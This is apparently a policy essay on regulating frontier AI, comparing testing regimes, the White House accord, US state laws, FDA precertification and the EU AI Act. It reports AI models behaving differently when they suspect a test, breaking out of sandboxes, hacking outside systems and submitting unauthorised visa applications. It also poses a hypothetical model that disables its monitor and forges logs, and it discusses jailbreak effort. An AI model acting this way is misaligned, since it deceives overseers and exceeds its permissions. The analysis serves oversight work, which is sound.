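Real incidents, as well as staged tests, can provide such evidence. In a July 2026 hacking test by the UK government, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible because the instruction to attack was unusual, but the prediction comes from the company that sells the model.

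Anthropic is also unsure why the newer models improved, though its researchers think training on boundaries may have helped. If so, a precautionary regulator would want scenarios the developer had never seen, because a model trained on similar ones could learn to handle the test better than it handles real work. A trust-based regulator might accept the developer's own test if the developer also had a duty to report what happens in use.

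### When a model recognises the test

Recent models often recognise that they are being tested, as *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes. The article is by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated.

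Models don't always mention it when they suspect a test. In April 2026, Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing anything about it. Researchers found this only by examining the model's internal states. Anthropic's researchers had already seen an even earlier model behave differently when it suspected a test, and concluded that this wasn't malicious. They may be right, since people also behave better when somebody is watching. But even without malice, the change in behavior is nearly as bad for a regulator, who wants to know how the model behaves when nobody is watching.

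Anthropic now scores transcripts for how far a model's awareness of a test shaped what it did. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge rates the influence from 1 to 10. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or higher, meaning that the judge could connect the awareness to a concrete choice. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

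In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves at a rate *m* otherwise. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be (1 − *a*)*m*. If *a* is 43%, a model with a true rate of 39% would still have a measured rate of 22%, so awareness on that scale can't explain a fall to 3.1%. For awareness to explain the whole fall, the model would have to recognise about 92% of the scenarios.

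Unfortunately, that is possible. The 43% comes from a different set of tests, and in one of AISI's tests a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an evaluation. But a model can consider that possibility without acting on it, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

A harmful model that recognises a safety test gets much the same score as a harmless one, which makes the test worse at telling the two apart. This affects good results more than bad ones, because misbehaviour by a model that suspects a test is still alarming, while good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety than the score suggests.

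An approval regime certifies a model on the basis of good test results, but those results may show only how the model behaves while being tested. A trust-based regime has much the same problem, because developers usually base their assurances on the same tests, so an honest developer can still be wrong. The one advantage of a trust-based regime is that its regulator expects to keep learning about the model after release, while a regulator in an approval regime may stop looking once it has issued the certificate.

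Testers can run the same task with and without signs that it is a test and compare the results. They can also study how models behave on tasks that weren't designed to tempt them to misbehave. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes running automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. In tests run inside its sandbox tooling, the monitors found no model breaking out to reach forbidden resources. They did find that models had used several configuration errors, though without compromising any outside system.

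### Tests of safeguards

Developers add safeguards so that they don't rely on the model alone. These include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on access, and monitors that check an agent's actions before they run. Experts test safeguards by trying to defeat them. The UK government reported in December 2025 that every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way. However, the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

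That result measures how much effort an attack takes, and whether that is enough depends on the attacker. Several hours of expert work will stop most casual attackers but not a well-funded group, and once someone shares a universal jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the work. A precautionary regulator could require safeguards to survive a set number of expert hours before release. Under a trust-based regime, the developer might release the model, pay outsiders for the weaknesses they find, and fix each one quickly, which works if the first person to find a weakness reports it.

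Safeguards also block harmless requests. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 for general use, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic considers the protection equally robust. The drop alone can't confirm this. If the earlier filters blocked 1,000 requests and 100 of them were dangerous, the 450 remaining blocks could include all 100 or none of them. A regulator would need to know how often the safeguards block harmless requests and how often they allow dangerous ones, measured on requests whose danger the testers already know. A model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Of the models in Anthropic's comparison, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security work, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

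Safeguards can prevent much of a model's bad behaviour. In the sandbox experiments, telling a model what kind of sandbox it was in, and that it should stop and report when it lacked permission, cut attempts to reach outside by 68% to 96%. When the researchers added a channel for reporting holes and an automatic check on each action, 杨 reports, misuse fell to 0% for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5, which had misused outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios without protection. A regulator would therefore restrict Mythos 5 if it judged the model by its propensity alone, but might not if it judged the whole system. Judging the whole system is reasonable only if the safeguards stay on, and in the July hacking test the cyber safeguards were off.

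### Joining the results in a safety case

A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It sets out a main claim, the supporting claims and the evidence for each, so that a reviewer can find the weakest claim. For the invoice agent, the main claim might be that customers will lose less than €1 million a year. The supporting claims would cover how often the agent makes mistakes, how much a single mistake can cost under the spending cap, and how quickly somebody would notice.

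Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is close to a real example. Its argument about misalignment, the pursuit of aims that the developer didn't intend, has eight numbered claims. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is "very unlikely". This claim rests on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how the company trained the models in question, and the results of alignment tests. Anthropic uses weaker wording for the individual supports, from "unlikely" to "somewhat unlikely", so the claim's strength comes from combining them.

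Several lines of evidence add less assurance when they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, and each line of evidence divides the odds by three. Four independent lines would bring the chance down to about 0.3%. If all four would look just as good for a misaligned model that recognises tests, they are worth little more than one, and the chance is nearer 8%. The real figure is presumably between the two, since an analysis of the training process doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

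By September, Anthropic had raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic deserves credit for changing the rating, but unplanned events prompted the change, which suggests that the planned tests had missed something.

Somebody has to judge the developer's safety case under either a precautionary or a trust-based regime. A precautionary regime would require the developer to submit the case before release, and any gap in the argument would count against the developer. Under a trust-based regime, the developer would write the case for its own use, perhaps publish it, and go ahead with the release unless somebody found a serious fault.

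Models could do some of the judging. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude. This is harmless as an extra check but would be of little use on its own, because a model that shares the flaws under review may well overlook them.

Human reviewers make mistakes too, though panels help somewhat. If three reviewers each had a 75% chance of being right and made independent mistakes, a majority of them would be right 84% of the time. Reviewers who trained at the same few laboratories would tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

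### Who runs the tests

| Tester | Access | Independence | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Complete, including internal states and failed runs | None | Highest for their own model |
| Commissioned auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Limited, since the developer chooses and pays | Varies, and the pool is small |
| Government institute | Whatever the developer grants or the law compels | High | High, especially on weapons and security |
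| Embedded evaluator | Close to an employee's | Depends on who pays and who can end the arrangement | High, and it grows with time in the company |

Testers with more access to a model tend to be less independent of its developer, and a lack of either access or independence can make the other useless. A fully independent tester who sees only a model's answers can't detect a suspicion the model never writes down. The developer's staff can detect it, but they work for a company that wants to release the model.

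Government testing comes closest to what a precautionary regulator wants. AISI tests systems before and after deployment and gives its findings to the developers, who use them to strengthen their safeguards. But this testing can be interrupted. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute could resume most evaluation work only around the start of October, once it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. If the law had required an AISI cyber test before every release, the pause would have delayed every new model for weeks, including safe ones. Without such a law, developers could release models that the government had not tested. A country that relies on one official tester has to choose between these two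 outcomes or pay for a second tester.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for legislation to provide for them, alongside risk assessments, testing and audits. He proposes giving them access like an employee's and says that Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. Their main advantage is that they can see test runs left out of reports. A developer that tests 27 versions and publishes the best one can fool a visiting auditor fairly easily, but it would struggle to fool an evaluator who had worked there all month. Embedded evaluators could also examine internal deployment, which begins before any release and may never be disclosed to outside testers.

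Evaluators who share an office with the developers for a year may come to see things as the developers do. The company can also end a voluntary arrangement whenever it wants, and its good behaviour before a damaging finding is weak evidence of what it would do after one. A precautionary regulator would choose the evaluators itself, pay them from a levy on the industry, rotate them, and treat a refusal of access as a failed test. A trust-based regulator could let the company pick its own evaluators, provided that they may publish what they find. The freedom to publish matters more than who pays the evaluators, because if their findings stay confidential, the public has only the company's word to rely on.

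### Proof that nobody can supply

AISI states that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of the most capable models, because the technology changes so fast. Opponents of precaution object that a regulator can't reasonably demand proof that the science cannot provide. They argue that every developer, however careful, would fail such a requirement, so it would amount to a ban that nobody had openly defended.

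Raman and colleagues would still err on the side of safety, with thresholds that are "good, not perfect". This is sensible. If engineers had done their best but still couldn't tell whether a bridge would hold, the city would keep it closed. The objection shows that the developer isn't to blame for the missing proof, but that isn't a reason for the public to bear the risk.

But the bridge example works because a collapse would be terrible and a detour is a minor inconvenience. A regulator can't infer from missing proof how likely the harm is, or how much benefit the restriction would prevent. Suppose the best available tests can lower the estimated chance that a system is harmful from 10% to 1%, and no further. Under the threshold formula, the regulator should then permit the system if a missed harm is less than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The invoice agent, with a spending cap, would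 probably qualify. The regulator is right to refuse a model that might help somebody start a pandemic, even though no developer could offer stronger evidence.

The developer can also ask for approval of a more limited release. If it cannot show that a model is safe for everyone to use, it may still be able to show that the model is safe with certain functions blocked, or with a few hundred vetted users. Anthropic already divides its releases this way. Fable and Mythos are the same model, and the general public gets the version that blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. A regulator could do the same, approving each kind of access when the evidence for it is good enough.

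## Rules that rely on trust: pledges, disclosure and audits

The rules for advanced AI in the United States that rely most on trust are promises companies make to the government, which the government cannot enforce. Several states rely on trust somewhat less. They let developers design their own safety plans but require them to publish the plans and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires audits.

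### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord isn't only about machines that outthink people. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control for the most advanced models:

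1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
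4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Large companies already handle their accounts in much this way, but they do so under securities law, and an American executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord creates no legal duties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

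If the company with the invoice agent had signed, it would not have to prove anything before Monday's release. Any evidence would come from its own controls and the auditor it chose. If they produced none, the agent would stay on sale, and only the company could withdraw it.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies have since agreed to some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a board committee meeting. An auditor hired in December may therefore have to wait a month for the company to write the standards to audit against. There is no deadline for finishing the audit.

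### The case for the accord and the case against it

The pledge's clearest advantage is speed. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who says Meta's chief executive began thinking about the pledge at a state dinner the week before. Congress, by contrast, has spent years on federal legislation without agreeing on any. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had made the recommendations of an earlier congressional task force obsolete. Companies can presumably revise a one-page pledge much faster than Congress can revise a statute.

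Trump also argued that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex. That is a fair point about expertise, but it is hard to reconcile with an accord that relies on outside auditors. The audits will be of little use if outsiders can't understand the models, and if some outsiders can, the government could hire them.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote experts on both sides. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including to invent better safety methods. His colleague Robin Jia doubts that anyone should put so much faith in self-policing after the year's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society says only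 liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

A shared pledge could also ease the competitive pressure on careful companies, because each knows that its main rivals have promised to take the same care. This works only if companies can see whether the others are keeping the promise. If an audit takes three months and nobody publishes the results, a company that skimps on it gains almost as much as it would have without the accord. The pledge also doesn't cover every rival. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

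The accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, but signatories and officials disagree about what comes next. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. The accord is an easy way to try out controls before making them compulsory if Amodei is right, but a substitute for the law that would have made them compulsory if Sacks is right.

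The administration has since added demands without adding penalties. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes how the White House's AI task force told companies to report and immediately fix rogue behaviour after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. The task force's leaders warned that late notification "will not be tolerated", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). An executive order from June only invites developers to give security agencies early access to their best hacking models, and *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) notes that the government can't use the review to block a launch. Officials can still pressure a company informally, for example by buying from a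 competitor. But a company can't know in advance what will trigger that pressure, and officials may apply it to a company they dislike for other reasons.

### How well companies kept earlier promises

The companies had made similar promises before. In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple joined in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous uses and to protect model weights.

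The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited companies' promises about particular models to those more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than the best one available without being bound by those promises. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

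Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero in that area, so the other five averaged about 54%.

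These scores measure disclosure, so the average is poor evidence that companies broke half their promises. A company may guard its weights well and say little about it, since a detailed description could help thieves. But outsiders can't rely on protection they have no way to check, and the average score is good evidence that the public couldn't tell whether companies had kept their promises.

The evidence from 2026 on self-policing is mixed. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, which is how self-policing should work. The next day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball adds that company emails showed executives calling for faster testing. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations'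 systems from test environments, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. A company could fully keep its 2023 promise to test for cyber risks and still cause such an incident by testing carelessly. The accord's clause about hacking closes part of that gap, which is a reason to favour pledges that companies can update quickly.

Companies can also weaken a pledge by revising it. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, its internal safety policy, allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Time magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic reasoned that stopping on its own would achieve little while competitors carried on. It replaced the promise partly with regular public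 risk reports.

Anthropic's reasoning may well be correct, and the risk reports have given critics something to examine. But a regulator still has to conclude from both revisions that a company has the strongest reason to rewrite a promise to stop when stopping is expensive, which is also when the promise matters most. Counting how many current promises a company keeps would miss this problem, because a company that withdraws each promise before breaking it would get a perfect score.

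### Trust but verify

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm before training the largest models. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a principle it called "trust but verify", and the state based a new law on it.

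*Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and twelve others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), explains the reasoning behind the law. The law responds to a form of the Collingridge dilemma by trying to produce the evidence that later rules will need. It leaves safety practices to the companies because they have most of the expertise, and makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices. The Carnegie report is sympathetic to this approach, and some of its contributors have ties to the industry. One of its writers, who also helped lead the California report, has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

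California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require more of developers than the accord does, but developers still don't have to prove that their models are safe.

| | White House accord | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the burden of proof? | Nobody has to prove safety before release | The company must disclose, and the state must prove a violation | The same, but the company must also undergo audits |
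| What counts as evidence? | The company's controls and the auditor it hires | Published safety plans and incident reports | The same, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| What happens when evidence is missing? | The system stays in use | The system stays in use, and the company may pay a fine | The system stays in use, and the company has broken the law |
| Who can stop the system? | The company | The company | The company |

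### One incident under three laws

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue does business in all three states. Its engineers use a new, unreleased model to write code. On Monday 1 March 2027, the model switches off a program that monitors its work, then forges the logs to hide this. Nobody is hurt. On Wednesday an engineer notices, and the company concludes that the model could do the same during a far more dangerous task.

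The company's duties under SB 53 began long before March. It must already have published a framework that describes how it assesses and addresses catastrophic risks and responds to incidents. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send California regular summaries of its assessments of those internal risks. These summaries are valuable because the state would otherwise know nothing about a model that the public can't use.

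Once the company knows about the forged logs, the deadlines are:

| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| Thursday 4 March | Tell an appropriate authority in California, but only if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Saturday 6 March | Report to New York, within 72 hours |
| Thursday 18 March | Report to California, within 15 days |
| 2028 | Undergo the first annual audit that Illinois requires |

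*New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by The Paypers, gives the 72-hour and 15-day limits. New York's limit will matter most, since a company that has written a report for one state can easily send it to another. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. With annual audits, though, an auditor might not look at the forged logs until ten months or more after the incident.

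If managers decide not to report an incident, the state may learn of it only from an engineer. SB 53 protects employees who work on such risks from retaliation when they report a serious danger to the authorities. This protection could easily be more useful than the reporting deadline, because the state can't enforce the deadline if nobody outside the company knows about the incident.

The fines are small for the companies involved. California can charge up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The laws' main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and even the smallest of these earns $1 million in about 17 hours. If reporting an incident would delay a launch and lose the company $40 million, a single fine would not persuade it to report, even if the state were certain to find out. Concealment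 could still be a mistake, because it would look terrible in a lawsuit and might provoke a stricter law. The fines work mainly by making it an offence not to report, which gives courts, customers and legislators a violation to respond to.

Many real incidents fall outside the reporting duty. In California, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts only if the model deceived its developer to evade controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and thereby showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The forged logs probably qualify, but the visa applications that a model submitted probably don't, since they hurt nobody and no report suggests that the model deceived Anthropic. The invoice agent's errors don't count either, because SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion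 in damage, from a single incident. Ziosi accepts that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A broader duty would be less burdensome than most safety rules, and it would cover incidents without casualties, which are the ones that can serve as warnings.

### What the laws do not let a state stop

The developer in the example can release its model the following week. None of the three laws requires it to get permission, and none creates an agency that can block a model's release because the model is dangerous. The New York legislature's original RAISE bill would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

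SB 53 gives a company's own promises some legal force. A large developer can be fined for breaking its published framework, even if the promise it broke was once voluntary. For example, if the framework says the company will not release a model that has evaded oversight until outside experts have examined it, releasing the model before that examination would be a violation.

Because companies write their own frameworks, they have a reason to keep their promises vague. A company that promises an outside examination risks a fine for skipping it, while one that promises only to "consider appropriate steps" risks almost nothing. A company can also change its framework, provided that it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. But publicity discourages vagueness, since customers and journalists can compare frameworks and ask why one is less specific than the others. That pressure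 is probably enough to keep the leading companies from publishing an empty framework, but it is unlikely to make them publish a strict one.

This is why the laws depend so heavily on someone acting on what they reveal. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that disclosure and private testing are no longer enough at the frontier, and that government testing "should be required before release". Microsoft has its own interests here, since a requirement limited to the models that define the frontier would fall largely on other developers. Still, a company of its size wants a compulsory test when legislators in three states have settled for disclosure.

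### Models below the threshold

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and New York uses the same figure. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Legislators chose computing power because developers can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a figure that undermines this choice. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. The threshold therefore misses some of the world's most capable models, which it was supposed to identify.

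Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under SB 53, and still need a framework, if it had trained even one model above the compute threshold. But many of the law's duties apply to individual models. A developer must publish a safety report when it releases a frontier model, and the law's definition of deception by a model also refers to frontier models. If the model that forged the logs had been trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, the company might have had nothing to report. This gap makes little difference to what the public knows about Claude, because Anthropic publishes long safety reports for its models anyway, but it would matter with a developer that disclosed only what the law required.

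The gap grows as training becomes more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms improve about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could use about an eighth as many operations to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53. Ball's worry about small companies can come true at the same time. The threshold can cover a large, inefficient model and miss an efficient one that is more dangerous.

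Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Officials who relied on those estimates would have thought the law covered models that it doesn't. Only the developer knows the true number, so officials have to trust the developer even on whether the law applies.

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting in January 2027. Lowering the figure sixfold each year would keep pace with Ho's estimate, but after three years it would be about 4.6 × 10^23, close to what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and would cover many harmless models. Relying on the revenue test would be better. If a company earns more than $500 million a year and has ever trained a frontier model, the state could apply every duty to all of the company's most capable models, regardless of how much compute they took to train.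 A few of the resulting reports would be unnecessary, but a company that size could afford to write them. This approach would still miss a small company with a very efficient and dangerous model, and finding one would require testing what models can do.

### Certifying the company instead of the product

If an inspector can establish that a developer is careful, perhaps the state could go further and approve the developer once, instead of reviewing each model. Ball's private overseers would work roughly this way, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has tried something similar with software.

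The FDA had a problem that AI regulators will recognise. It had designed its reviews for physical devices that change every few years, while software companies update their products every few weeks. In 2017 it started a precertification pilot and chose nine companies from more than 100 applicants, including Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Roche and Samsung. The plan had four steps:

1. The FDA would appraise the company's culture and record on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and proactive improvement.
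2. It would use the risk of each new product to decide how much review the product needed.
3. A certified company's low-risk products could go on sale without review, and riskier ones would get a shorter review than usual.
4. The company would collect data on how its products performed in use, and the FDA would use them to check that its trust was justified.

This approach relies less on trust than the accord or the state laws do. The company had to show that it deserved trust before it received any benefit. Without that evidence, its products would go through the ordinary review. The FDA also kept its usual power to act against a dangerous product.

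The pilot ended in September 2022 without becoming a permanent programme. In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, the FDA concluded that it couldn't put the approach into practice unless Congress changed the law. Critics in the Senate had questioned the FDA's legal authority as early as 2018. The FDA had also found few suitable products on which to try the idea. No certified company's product went on to injure patients, but the FDA never used the approach at scale, so the pilot doesn't show whether certifying companies is safe or dangerous.

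In the pilot, the FDA planned to put some products through both the new route and the ordinary review, to see whether the two reached the same answer. This check is worth copying, and a regulator could use it with AI developers. If inspectors certified ten companies as careful, the regulator could fully test their next 30 models. The certificate would be useful if only one model had serious faults, but not if ten did.

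The comparison is harder for the most advanced AI. Medical software usually has a defined purpose, and doctors can say what a bad result looks like. A general-purpose model has no fixed purpose, and its predecessors' clean record is weak evidence about any new abilities. Certification seems most promising for frequent, minor updates to a product such as the invoice agent, where fully reviewing each change would take longer than making it. For a new model much more capable than the last, the state would need to examine the model as well as the company.

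## Rules that require proof or permission before use

The developer whose model forged its logs could still sell that model the following week in California, New York or Illinois. Under a precautionary regime, the developer would first have to show that the model was safe enough. Most European rules let the developer judge this itself. Several American bills would have outside testers or officials decide, but none of them is law.

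### One model's application

Suppose a country adopts a full licensing law, and the developer applies to sell the log-forging model there.

Whether a law covers a model can depend on how much computing power the developer used to train it. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls just under the threshold in California and New York, but well over the one in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" above 10^25. Mistakes about coverage are more serious under a licensing law than under a disclosure law, because the developer of a harmless model covered by accident loses months of sales instead of spending a few days on paperwork. A sensible law might therefore use revenue or computing power to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide which must apply for a license.

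The developer then submits a safety case and the results of every test, including the failures, and provides access to the model. It would have to explain why the model forged the logs and why the new safeguards would catch a second attempt. European law already requires developers to prepare much of this material, but not always to submit it.

An official, a government-licensed private body or a court can then decide whether to allow the product. A June 2026 draft by members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan used private bodies and courts. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, if a private verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. This protects developers from a hasty official, but the product goes on sale unless a verifier, an attorney general and a judge all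 act in time.

The decision also needs a standard of proof. Suppose reviewers study the forged logs and estimate a 3% chance that the model would cause a catastrophe in its first year on sale. If the law makes the developer show that the chance is below 1 in 1,000, the model stays off the market. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress. The bill would allow a model to be blocked only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The model in this example would probably go on sale under the bill, because a 3% chance within a year is foreseeable but few judges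 would call it imminent.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the draft bill arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Such a high bar is reasonable for an emergency order against a product that millions of people already use, but it is much harder to defend as the only test before release, when waiting does less harm and nobody yet depends on the model.

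The agency may also fail to answer. Suppose it can review 12 models a year and developers submit 20. If silence counts as approval, eight models a year go on sale without a finished review. If silence counts as refusal, the queue grows by eight a year, reaching 24 models, or two years' work, after three years. Under the AI Act, a company that wants to test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions must submit a plan, which counts as approved after 30 days without a reply unless national law rules out approval by silence. This is tolerable for a small supervised trial, but it would be a poor rule for the log-forging model. A better rule might let the developer serve a few hundred vetted customers once the deadline passes, and require the agency to explain the delay publicly.

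Finally, a developer needs a way to appeal an agency's decision against it. A court could check only that the agency followed the law, or it could reweigh the evidence, which few judges are equipped to do for a language model. Whether the model can be sold during the appeal matters at least as much. If it stays on sale for the two years a case might take, the developer gains from appealing even when it expects to lose.

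### Who assesses and who approves in the EU

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, rarely requires a company to ask for permission, despite its reputation as the world's most precautionary AI law. Suppose the company with the invoice agent also sells a version that ranks job applicants. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company must manage the risks, check its data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. It must then complete a conformity assessment, which means showing that the system meets these requirements. For most uses on the list, the company does this itself, without outside approval. It signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database. Paying invoices isn't on the list, so these requirements don't apply to the original agent.

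Some biometric systems, and AI in products such as many medical devices, need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products. The body is independent of the company, but the company usually chooses and pays it.

The Act's clearest permission rule requires police to get authorisation from a judge or an independent authority before using live facial recognition in public places. In an emergency, they can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data. No similar rule applies to the release of a powerful model.

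The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to delay them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Technical standards were running late, and companies complained, with some justification, that they couldn't comply with requirements that hadn't been specified. Until the new dates, companies can put high-risk systems on the market without meeting these duties. The delay will also have lasting effects, because systems already on the market when the duties start will mostly stay exempt unless their makers change the design significantly.

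The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every developer must document its model and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. If a model poses systemic risk, the developer must also:

- tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets, or will meet, the threshold;
- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
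- reduce the systemic risks that it finds;
- report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The developer of the log-forging model would have to do all of this, but it could then release the model without waiting for the Commission to respond. The Commission's main powers apply after release. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

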